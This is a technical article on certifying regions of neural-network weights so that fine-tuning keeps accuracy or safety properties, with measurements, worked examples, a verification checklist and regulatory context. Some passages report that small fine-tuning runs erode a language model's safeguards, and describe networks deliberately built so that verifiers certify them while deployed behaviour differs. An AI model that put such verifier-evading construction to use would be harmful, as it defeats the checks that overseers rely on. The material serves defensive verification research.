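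The 10% figure exaggerates the problem, because clipping would cut only the fourth change and preserve 99% of the update's length. But if the new task depends on weight 4, the network still won't learn it, so a developer also has to measure accuracy on the new task to know how clipping affects the network.

In a deep network, these measures are more informative when computed separately for each layer. IBP's bounds grow with depth, so the early layers have by far the narrowest intervals, and a single ratio for the whole network would describe only the layer with the narrowest intervals.

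### Certified sizes so far

The table collects certified sizes from the work described in earlier sections.

| Source and network | Weights covered | Shape | Size | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, ten-layer networks on four image data sets | Layer 10 only | Uniform box | 0.0083 to 0.035 | An image keeps its class |
| Weng and colleagues, same networks | Layer 7 only | Uniform box | 0.000002 to 0.000004 | An image keeps its class |
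| Tumlin and colleagues, MNIST network with five hidden layers | Layer fc_4 only | Uniform box | 0.2% of the layer's weight range | 69 of 100 images keep their class |
| Bansal and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | All | Euclidean ball | 1.0 | Median trigger-set accuracy of noisy copies is at least 51% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | All | Euclidean ball | 0.0038 | Average safety score of noisy copies is at least 0.5 |
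| Wołczyk and colleagues, small image networks | All shared weights | Box with a width per weight | Starts at 1 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, then shrinks | Training accuracy stays above a chosen share of its original value |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, small image network or classifier on frozen features | All, or the classifier only | Box with a width per weight | Varies by weight | Accuracy stays above a minimum |
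| Anisimov and colleagues, game-playing agents | All weights that choose moves | Box with a width per weight | Varies by weight | Top move is safe in every listed state |

The boxes in the last three rows are the most relevant to fine-tuning, but their sizes are the least documented. Elmecker-Plakolm et al. and Anisimov et al. report what their boxes guarantee and how well a network learns inside them, but not how wide the boxes are. Anisimov et al. leave analyzing region size, and how it depends on the network's architecture, to future work.

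In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk and colleagues plot the sum of all interval half-widths during training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The sum falls faster when the guaranteed accuracy is higher, though the weights still have some room to move even at the strictest setting. The sum doesn't show how that room is divided among the weights. In a network with a million weights, a sum of 1,000 could mean every weight can move by 0.001, or 1,000 weights can move by 1 and the rest are frozen.

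The region's size can't be inferred from good accuracy after training either. When the guarantee was only 5% of the original accuracy, their network kept more than 90% accuracy on the first task. Training stayed near good weights even though the region allowed very bad ones.

### How far fine-tuning moves weights

An early measurement on language models comes from Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be? Learning efficient language models*. They found that fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, stayed close to the pretrained weights, and that the distance varied from layer to layer. That distance may still be large compared with a certified region.

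Bansal et al. and Chen et al. measured displacements in the same studies that produced their certificates. The last column shows each length divided by the square root of the number of weights, which is how much each weight would have changed if all had moved equally.

| Network | Fine-tuning | Length | Change per weight if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | One epoch, low learning rate | 2.85 | 0.0009 |
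| ResNet-18 | One epoch, ten times that learning rate | 19.93 | 0.006 |
| Language model, 127 million weights | C4 web text, shorter run | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| Language model, 127 million weights | C4 web text, longer run | 3.9 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, about 7 billion weights | A few steps on harmful data | 0.071 | 0.0000008 |

For two of these networks, we can compare the displacement and the certified distance in the same units. One epoch of fine-tuning moved ResNet-18's weights between 2.9 and 20 times the certified distance of 1.0, so the certificate covers between 5% and 35% of the update. For Qwen2.5-7B, the certified distance of 0.0038 covers about 5% of the displacement in the shortest run.

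The half-widths are not published, but the experiments with game-playing agents still allow a comparison. Every policy in the certified box is safe in all the listed dangerous states, so an agent that ends up unsafe in any of them must have left the box. On the diagonal 4×4 map of Frozen Lake, unprotected fine-tuning left agents safe in 53% of these states on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points over ten runs. If even one of the ten agents had remained fully safe, the standard deviation would have been at least 15 points. All ten therefore ended outside the box, so in every run at least one weight moved further than its half-width. Ordinary fine-tuning left the box even though Anisimov and colleagues found policies inside it that solved the second task every time on that map.

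A developer can also use the training settings to estimate how far weights move. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. After T steps at learning rate η, a weight has moved by about Tη if all the steps went in the same direction and by about √T × η if their directions were random. The Frozen Lake agents trained for at least 3,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 before the first early-stopping check. If the optimizer was Adam, as is usual for PPO, a typical weight moved between 0.017 and 0.96 by this estimate. Even the low end is far outside a box with half-widths of 0.00001.

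Low-rank updates aren't necessarily more likely to stay inside a box. Suppose a LoRA update changes a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with rank 8. One thin matrix keeps its random starting values of about 0.03, while the other's 8,000 entries start at zero and move by about 0.001 each. Each weight's change is then the sum of eight products of about 0.00003 with mixed signs, or roughly 0.00008. All million weights move, and about 90% of them would leave a box of half-width 0.00001. For a low-rank update, the useful comparison is between the changes in those 8,000 entries and the certified limits on them.

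### Starting from the retraining distance

Research on counterfactual explanations first measures how far retraining moves the weights, then certifies over that distance. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change to their data would have led to a different decision, such as how much more income would have secured a loan. The advice can become wrong when the lender retrains its model. *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) uses interval arithmetic to check whether an explanation remains valid for every network whose weights have moved by at most a given amount.

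For example, suppose a lender approves an application if 2x₁ − x₂ − 5 is positive, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 4 scores −1. Raising the income to 4.6 gives a score of 0.2, so the simplest advice is to raise it to 4.6. But suppose retraining typically changes each of the two input weights by up to 0.1. The worst score at 4.6 is then 1.9 × 4.6 − 1.1 × 4 − 5 = −0.66, so the applicant may still be rejected. At an income of 5, the worst score is 9.5 − 4.4 − 5 = 0.1, so the applicant would be approved after any retraining within that range.

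The lender can choose the input here, so it can ask for a larger margin until the certificate covers the measured distance. A developer protecting a fixed set of test examples can't move them away from the decision boundary, but can work in the same order, first measuring the displacement of a few trial runs and then trying to certify a region large enough to contain it. If that fails, the size of the shortfall shows how much has to change.

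### An estimate for a linear head

The linear layer on frozen embeddings is the easiest case to calculate. Tsai and colleagues prove that if every weight in the last layer moves by at most ε, the margin between two classes changes by at most 2ε‖z‖₁. Here z is the list of values entering the layer and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The factor of 2 is there because the correct class can lose ε‖z‖₁ while the other class gains as much. A uniform box therefore protects an example as long as its half-width is below:

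margin / (2‖z‖₁)

If an embedding has 3,072 entries and a length of 1, the sum of its absolute values is at most √3,072, or about 55.4. It reaches that maximum only if all entries are equally large in absolute value. If the entries look like draws from a bell curve, the sum is about 80% of the maximum, or 44. With a margin of 2, the half-width is then 2/88, or about 0.023. In the least favorable case, when the sum is at its maximum, the half-width is 0.018.

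Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained their heads on language-model embeddings with a learning rate of 0.0005. If the optimizer is Adam, a weight needs about 45 steps in one direction to move 0.023. One pass over 10,000 texts with their batch size of 64 takes 157 steps, so a weight would move by about 0.006 if its steps went in random directions and by 0.078 if they all went the same way. The box's limit of 0.023 lies between these two distances. Many weights would stay inside the box without any clipping, but those that the new data push consistently in one direction would leave it.

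The margin of 2 is the most optimistic assumption in this estimate, because margins vary from text to text. With the typical embedding above, a box of half-width r certifies the texts whose margin is above about 88r. To certify 90% of texts, the developer has to base r on the margin that 90% of texts exceed. If that margin is 0.4, the half-width falls to 0.0045, which is nine Adam steps.

The result depends heavily on the optimizer. For a unit-length embedding and a margin of 2, every update of Euclidean length below √2, or about 1.41, is safe. A step of plain gradient descent at the same learning rate changes the head by at most 0.0007, because the gradient for a text is its embedding multiplied by errors in the predicted probabilities. Leaving the ball would take at least 2,000 steps, so a run of 157 steps keeps the guarantee without projection. But those 157 steps can change any text's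 margin by at most 0.16, so the head would learn very little.

### The same margin in a deeper network

To see the effect of depth, we add three hidden layers of 256 units between the embedding and the class scores. For simplicity, we assume the network has no activation functions and its hidden layers have random weights that keep vectors at length 1. The absolute values of the entries in a typical hidden vector then sum to about 12.8, as do those of the weights entering a hidden unit. We choose the smallest class weights that allow a margin of 2, so the absolute differences between the two classes' weights sum to about 25.5.

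The certified half-widths below come from the weight-sum bound of Tsai and colleagues. Because this network is linear, we can also calculate exactly how far each layer can move before the margin reaches zero.

| Layer that moves | Certified half-width | Adam steps at 0.0005 | Exact half-width | Adam steps at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000011 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00048 | 1 | 0.0061 | 12 |
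| 3 | 0.0061 | 12 | 0.0061 | 12 |
| 4 (class scores) | 0.078 | 157 | 0.078 | 157 |

The last layer can be fine-tuned for a full pass over the data and stay within its certified interval, while the first layer would leave its interval within a fiftieth of a step. If all four layers may change at once by the same amount, the certified half-width is about 0.00001.

The certified half-width for layer 1 is small for two reasons. First, the bound loosens with depth, which makes the certified half-width about 160 times smaller than the exact one. Second, the exact half-width is itself 44 times smaller than for layer 4, because many more weights in layer 1 feed into the same margin and smaller changes to each can erase it. Even a perfect verifier would certify only 3.5 Adam steps in layer 1.

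The exact half-width describes the worst combination of signs. If each weight in layer 1 moved by 0.0018 with a random sign, the margin would typically shift by 0.0035 instead of 2. Real fine-tuning falls somewhere between these two cases. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. If the new data gave a protected text the opposite label, a first step on that text alone would go exactly toward the worst corner of the box, but if the new data are unrelated to the protected text, most of the change in its margin cancels.

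### Is the bound loose, or does the property fail?

A certified region may be small because the bound is too loose to prove a property that holds over a wider region, or because the property actually fails nearby. A better verifier helps only in the first case.

An attack on the weights can show how much room there is to enlarge a certified region. The attacker starts at the original weights and uses gradients to reduce the margin on a protected example, clipping the weights to a box of half-width d. If the attack finds a network that fails, no sound method can certify that box or any larger one around the same weights. The true limit then lies between the certified half-width and d. If the two are close, tighter bounds are not worth the effort. If they are far apart, the cause could be a loose bound or a weak attack.

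For four data sets, Weng and colleagues published both the certified half-width and the largest weight change made by their attack. The attack changes one layer so that chosen images receive chosen wrong labels, and it tries to keep the labels of other images unchanged. The table shows the largest weight change divided by the certified half-width.

| Data set | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 (last) |
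|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21,000 | 1,800 | 170 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12,500 | 1,300 | 110 | 9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5,800 | 480 | 45 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 800 | 80 | 6 |

In the last column, the certified half-width for an image is exact, because only the last layer varies, so its inputs are fixed and each class has its own weights. The remaining factor of 3 to 9 must come from the attack, which has to do more than flip one image, or from differences between the images that each number describes. If the attack overshoots by the same factor in layer 7, the property there holds for weight changes roughly 1,300 to 2,400 times as large as those certified. This is a rough estimate, since the overshoot may differ between layers. Loose bounds still appear to be the main problem in earlier layers, because the attack's weight changes shrink by a factor of only 1.7 to 4.4 between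 layers 10 and 7.

The same attack also limits the accuracy that a certificate could guarantee. On MNIST, changing layer 7 by at most 0.042 per weight reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 94%. A uniform box of that half-width therefore contains a network with 94% accuracy, so no certificate for the box can guarantee more. On CIFAR-10, a change of at most 0.036 reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 50.2%.

For language models, the evidence suggests that safety really does fail within the distances that fine-tuning covers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note from earlier research that fine-tuning can quickly erode a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. The harmful run that moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.071 shows that no ball of that radius around the original weights can be certified as safe. This was the smallest movement that Chen and colleagues measured, so none of their fine-tuned versions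 of the model could lie inside a certified ball around the original weights.

The argument rules out balls but not every shape. A region could extend far in the directions ordinary fine-tuning uses and remain very thin in the direction of the harmful run. Nobody has yet certified such a region for a large language model. Finding one would require knowing which directions are harmful, and a box can't exclude a combination of weight changes without also limiting the weights involved.

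### Can the gap close?

The strongest evidence that certified regions can contain real fine-tuning steps comes from heads and small policies. By the estimate above, a head's certified box is about as large as its displacement. Optimized boxes improve on this because their intervals can vary in width from weight to weight. If a developer freezes 85% of the head's weights, the remaining 15% can have intervals about 6.7 times as wide, which raises the limit from 45 Adam steps to about 300. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze 85% in their language-model experiments with a sample of the next task. Choosing the weights with synaptic intelligence noticeably improved both the guarantee and accuracy on the new task.

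Training can also widen the region before the search. Anisimov and colleagues train their agents further on the listed dangerous states until every top move is safe, and only then certify. Larger margins allow larger boxes, but larger boxes don't always leave more room to learn. For example, doubling all the weights in a linear head doubles every margin and every certified half-width without changing any prediction. A new task would then need weight changes twice as large, so the room to learn would be the same.

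For a linear head, high dimension has little effect on the gap between certified regions and real fine-tuning steps, though it is often given as a reason the gap can't close. The certified half-width shrinks as embeddings get longer, from about 0.045 with 768 entries to 0.023 with 3,072 and 0.011 with 12,288. But the same weight change also has a larger effect on the margin in a longer embedding, so learning a new text takes proportionally smaller changes and the ratio of displacement to half-width stays the same.

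Depth is a more serious obstacle. In the four-layer example, the certified half-width for layer 1 was 160 times smaller than the exact one, but the displacement needed to learn a task doesn't shrink by a similar factor. Tighter bounds could close some of that gap, but they take more compute. Even the exact half-widths would allow only a few Adam steps in the early layers if the new data moved the weights in the worst direction for the protected examples.

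For a linear head, the gap between the certified region and a real fine-tuning step is small enough for a certificate to be practical today. In small networks, ordinary updates leave the certified box, but clipped training can find a good solution inside it. For the early layers of deep networks, the gap is many orders of magnitude with current bounds, and part of it would remain even with perfect bounds. The most promising approach is to direct the update toward weights that can change more without leaving the certified region, mainly in the last layers, instead of trying to certify the result of ordinary fine-tuning.

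No deterministic method described so far has certified all the layers of a large transformer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that their method can in principle start from a model of any size, but in their language-model experiments they certify only a linear layer on top of the language model. The smoothing certificate for Qwen2.5-7B covers every weight, but it applies only to the average of noisy copies of the model.

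The deterministic approach becomes impractical even for a simple stack of layers. If ten hidden layers like those in the example lie between a layer and the last layer before the class scores, the earlier layer's certified half-width is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size could not change at all without leaving the certified region.

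## Checking a certificate, and when to re-verify instead

Someone who receives an updated model with a certificate has to confirm that the proof is valid and that the deployed system is one of the networks it covers. A mistake in either check is easy to miss, because the model runs normally without a valid certificate.

If the certificate lists the examples on which the verifier succeeded, the recipient can check for several mistakes at once by running the deployed system on those examples. Every network in the region classifies all of them correctly, so a single error shows that the certificate doesn't apply to the system. A perfect score doesn't show that the certificate applies, because a network outside the region may also get every example right.

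### Weights that move after the check

The check has to compare the limits with the exact weights the network will run with. Clipping during training leaves many weights exactly on a limit, and later rounding pushes about half of those outside. Suppose clipping has set a weight to its upper limit of 0.7006. In a common 16-bit format, 0.70020 and 0.70068 are consecutive values. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.70068, which is above the limit. Rounding down gives 0.70020, which is allowed if the lower limit is 0.70020 or lower. If the lower limit is 0.7003, the format has no value between the limits, so a network in that format can't keep the certificate.

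This mistake shows only in the deployed file, since the training checkpoint still passes the check. A developer who knows the format in advance can train in a box that is narrower on each side by the largest rounding error. If the half-width is 0.01 and rounding moves weights by up to 0.004, training can use a half-width of 0.006.

Low-rank updates cause a similar error, because the fine-tuning file contains two thin matrices instead of the changed weights. The checker has to multiply them, apply any scaling factor and add the result to the original weights before comparing those weights with the box. If a model combines two updates, checking each one separately isn't enough. For example, if a weight may move by at most 0.01, updates of 0.008 and 0.007 each stay inside the box, but together they move the weight by 0.015, which is outside it.

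### Changes outside the certified weights

Batch normalization subtracts a running mean from each unit's value and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Training software usually stores these statistics separately from the trainable weights and may update them even when every weight is frozen. Suppose a unit's value is 3, the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized value is 1 and a ReLU passes it on. If new data raise the running mean to 3.5, the normalized value becomes −0.5 and the ReLU outputs zero. A program that compares only trainable weights would not detect this change.

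A new output class can also break a certificate. Suppose the proof puts the correct class's score at 2.0 or more and every other score at 1.8 or less. If the developer adds a class that scores 2.3 on the same example, the network can misclassify it even though every old weight is within its limits. If the output layer has more rows than the certificate has limits for, a class has been added. Including spare outputs in the original proof avoids the problem.

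A classification head trained on a commercial embedding model depends on weights that the developer never sees and the provider may replace. The developer can store the embeddings of some reference inputs and recompute them before each release. The margin between two classes changes by at most the length of the embedding's change times the length of the difference between the classes' weight vectors. If those lengths are 0.001 and 4, the margin changes by at most 0.004. If the change is much larger, the certificate needs a new proof. The same comparison can detect changes in preprocessing, such as pixel values that now run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

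### Arithmetic on the deployed machine

Most proofs treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but computers round after every operation, so the result of a sum depends on its order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting first gives 1. The order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

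Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness (bounding the exact output) from practical soundness (bounding every output the deployed machine can produce). They prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always contains the exact output. It also contains the machine's output if the machine uses one fixed order of operations and the verifier follows the same order with the same precision. But if the machine may use any order, a verifier that follows only one can miss some outputs. Simple choices such as adding the largest numbers first don't solve this, and Szász et al. suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

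They also built digit classifiers whose behavior depends on the deployment environment. One had 98.11% test accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run in PyTorch on a GPU, had 0.11% accuracy on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. They tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration failed on at least two kinds of network, certifying images whose classification could change in deployment.

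These networks were designed to deceive, so the result matters most when the model's supplier might be malicious. For a network that wasn't designed this way, the margin only has to be larger than the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a textbook bound on the error of a sum of n products, added in any order, is about n × 0.00000006 × S, where S is the sum of the products' absolute values. For a head with 3,072 inputs and S = 10, that is 0.0018 per score, or about 0.004 for a margin. Requiring a worst-case margin of 0.004 instead of zero therefore covers every order of additions in the head.

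For the suspicious sum above, S is about 34 million, so the same bound allows an error of about 6, and no certificate that included that error would pass. If the hardware also adds in 16-bit arithmetic, the head's bound grows to about 15 per score and is useless. In a deep network, each layer's rounding error also passes through the later layers, so the verifier has to add rounding error to the interval at every layer.

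### Properties and data that don't match the use

A certificate for a list of inputs covers only those inputs. The developer of a game-playing agent can log the dangerous states the agent meets and count those missing from the list. This count usually rises when the agent plays on a new map.

The agent's decision rule also has to match the one the certificate assumes. The *SafeAdapt* certificate, for example, doesn't cover an agent that samples its actions. The deployed configuration shows which rule the agent uses.

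A certificate on soft accuracy is weaker than one on true accuracy, but it still implies a lower bound on true accuracy. A misclassified example gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so a network with soft accuracy s has a true accuracy of at least 2s − 1. A guarantee of 90% soft accuracy therefore guarantees at least 80% true accuracy. The substitution can sometimes be spotted from the certified value. True accuracy on 200 examples is always a multiple of 0.5%, so a certified 81.37%, before any deduction for sampling error, must be a different measure.

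If the certification sample was reused, the verifier's success rate drops on fresh data. Suppose the verifier succeeded on 94% of the original sample but only 89% of 1,000 new examples from the same source. Sampling error on the new examples is about 1 percentage point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The bound from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues requires independent random examples, which rules out hand-picking difficult ones.

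A valid certificate loses relevance when the data change. If it guarantees 92.5% accuracy on the original kind of message and 20% of today's messages are of a new kind, the guarantee for the current mix is only 74%. The developer can label a new sample and run the verifier on it with the same box, without another search. If the old answers are now wrong, perhaps because a moderation policy has changed, the developer needs a new specification, since the box may prevent the network from learning the right answers.

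### An ordered checklist

The order puts checks of the documents before those that need computation.

1. Read the specification, and confirm that it covers the inputs and decision rule in use.
2. Confirm that the certified number measures the true property, and that nobody used the certification sample to train the network or to find or choose the region.
3. Compare the frozen weights, normalization statistics, preprocessing and number of outputs with those in the proof.
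4. Merge all updates, convert the weights to their final format and compare each one with its limits.
5. Confirm that the worst-case margin is larger than the rounding error on the deployed hardware.
6. Run the deployed system on the certified examples. One error is enough to reject the certificate.
7. Run the verifier on a fresh labeled sample from current use.

After a failure at step 4 alone, verifying the updated network by itself can still settle whether it meets the specification.

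### One region or a proof for every update

In the Split-MNIST timing test, plain training took 16 seconds, and using a certified region added 27. The search for the region took 13 of those 27 seconds and happens once. The other 14 came mostly from projection, which happens at every update.

Certifying once is cheaper than verifying each update when the number of updates K satisfies:

K > R / (V − P − aL)

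R is the cost of finding and certifying the region, V is the cost of verifying one updated network, and P is the extra training cost per update. The accuracy lost by staying inside the region is a, in percentage points, and L is the value of one point over the life of an update, in the same units as the costs. If V is no larger than P + aL, re-verifying every update costs less than using the region, however many updates there are.

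Suppose the region takes 40 hours to compute, each verification takes 6 hours and projection adds 1 hour per update. If staying inside the region lowers accuracy by one point, and that loss is counted as 2 hours per update, the region comes out ahead of re-verifying from the 14th update. If it lowers accuracy by three points, the region never comes out ahead. Failed updates also add to the time spent on re-verification. If a quarter of them fail and each takes 8 hours to redo, the effective V rises by 2 hours, and the region in the first case comes out ahead from the 9th update. The accuracy loss can differ between tasks, and in Frozen Lake only the largest map showed one.

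For a fixed list of inputs, V is tiny, because verifying a network only means running it on them. This takes seconds for a small MNIST network, less than the 14 seconds of extra training, so a developer who has the data and controls the training should test each update. The region has one statistical advantage because one sample covers all its networks. A developer who tests many updates on the same examples needs a larger deduction for sampling error, and even that isn't enough if later updates depend on earlier test results.

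### What one verification can handle

Verification takes a lot of computation when the specification covers a set of inputs, such as every image close to a given one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a contest with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each benchmark was a set of related problems whose time limits could total at most six hours, for example 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each. Each tool ran on a single cloud machine, and the most powerful GPU available had 24 GB of memory.

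Seven tools finished, with α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT in the first three places. The benchmarks included aircraft collision avoidance and image classification on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. α,β-CROWN also supports transformers, according to its developers. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The six-hour limit is a rough upper bound on V for tasks like these, but a verifier that times out returns no answer. A developer who relies on verifying each update therefore needs a fallback, such as keeping the previous model.

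Reusing earlier proofs could reduce V. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of on and off ReLUs that a verifier has ruled out, so that it can skip them in later problems. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. However, their proof of soundness requires the same network in both problems, so the records can't be reused after a weight update. The method can still help when a developer checks several related properties of one updated network.

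The two approaches can be combined. The developer trains without clipping and checks whether the result is in the box, which takes almost no time. If it is, no further proof is necessary; otherwise, the verifier examines that one network. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and certifying the region saves time overall once the verifications it avoids would have taken longer than R. With R at 40 hours, V at 6 hours and 30% of updates inside the box, that happens after 23 updates. Ordinary fine-tuning of deep networks usually leaves the box, so the share of updates inside it is likely to be close to zero.

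### When the guarantee has to come first

The formula assumes that the developer can verify every update, which a publisher can't do when others fine-tune its model on private data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a region certified in advance could support enforceable terms of use for those who fine-tune the model. A box alone can't stop someone who wants to remove a safeguard, since they can ignore its limits. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can enforce the limits by clipping every update.

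A region certificate is also useful when a developer must delete the test data, for example because patients consented to its use only for a limited time. After the deletion, the developer can't test new updates on those records, but the certificate still covers any update whose weights stay inside the box. Nobody can repeat the proof without the data, so an independent party should check it before the deletion.

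Regulators are the third case. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get planned changes reviewed in advance. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), comes from the Food and Drug Administration and lists three parts for such a plan:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
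- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the maker then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan describes. According to Healthcare Dive, the changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

FDA's summary of the guidance doesn't mention mathematical proofs, and none of the three parts requires one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took their stricter account of the rules from principles published in 2023. The current guidance is closer to agreeing on a test in advance. The version it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan describe its methods for performance evaluation, data management, retraining and updates.

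A certified region could serve in such a plan as a retraining rule, with every update clipped to the box, and as evidence that updates will preserve existing performance. It couldn't replace the rest of the plan. A box permits any update inside it, whereas the 2024 version of FDA's guidance recommended a "limited number" of specific modifications, according to FDA Law Blog (2025). The certificate also doesn't show that an update improves anything for patients. The guidance isn't binding, and the 2024 text allows other approaches that satisfy the law, so a maker could propose a proof as part of its evidence.

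Devices built on large models raise the problem of the frozen part again. FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and is taking comments until October 19. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no policy but raises the possibility of monitoring both the manufacturer's model and the foundation model under it. A manufacturer that certifies only a head would also need to monitor the foundation model.
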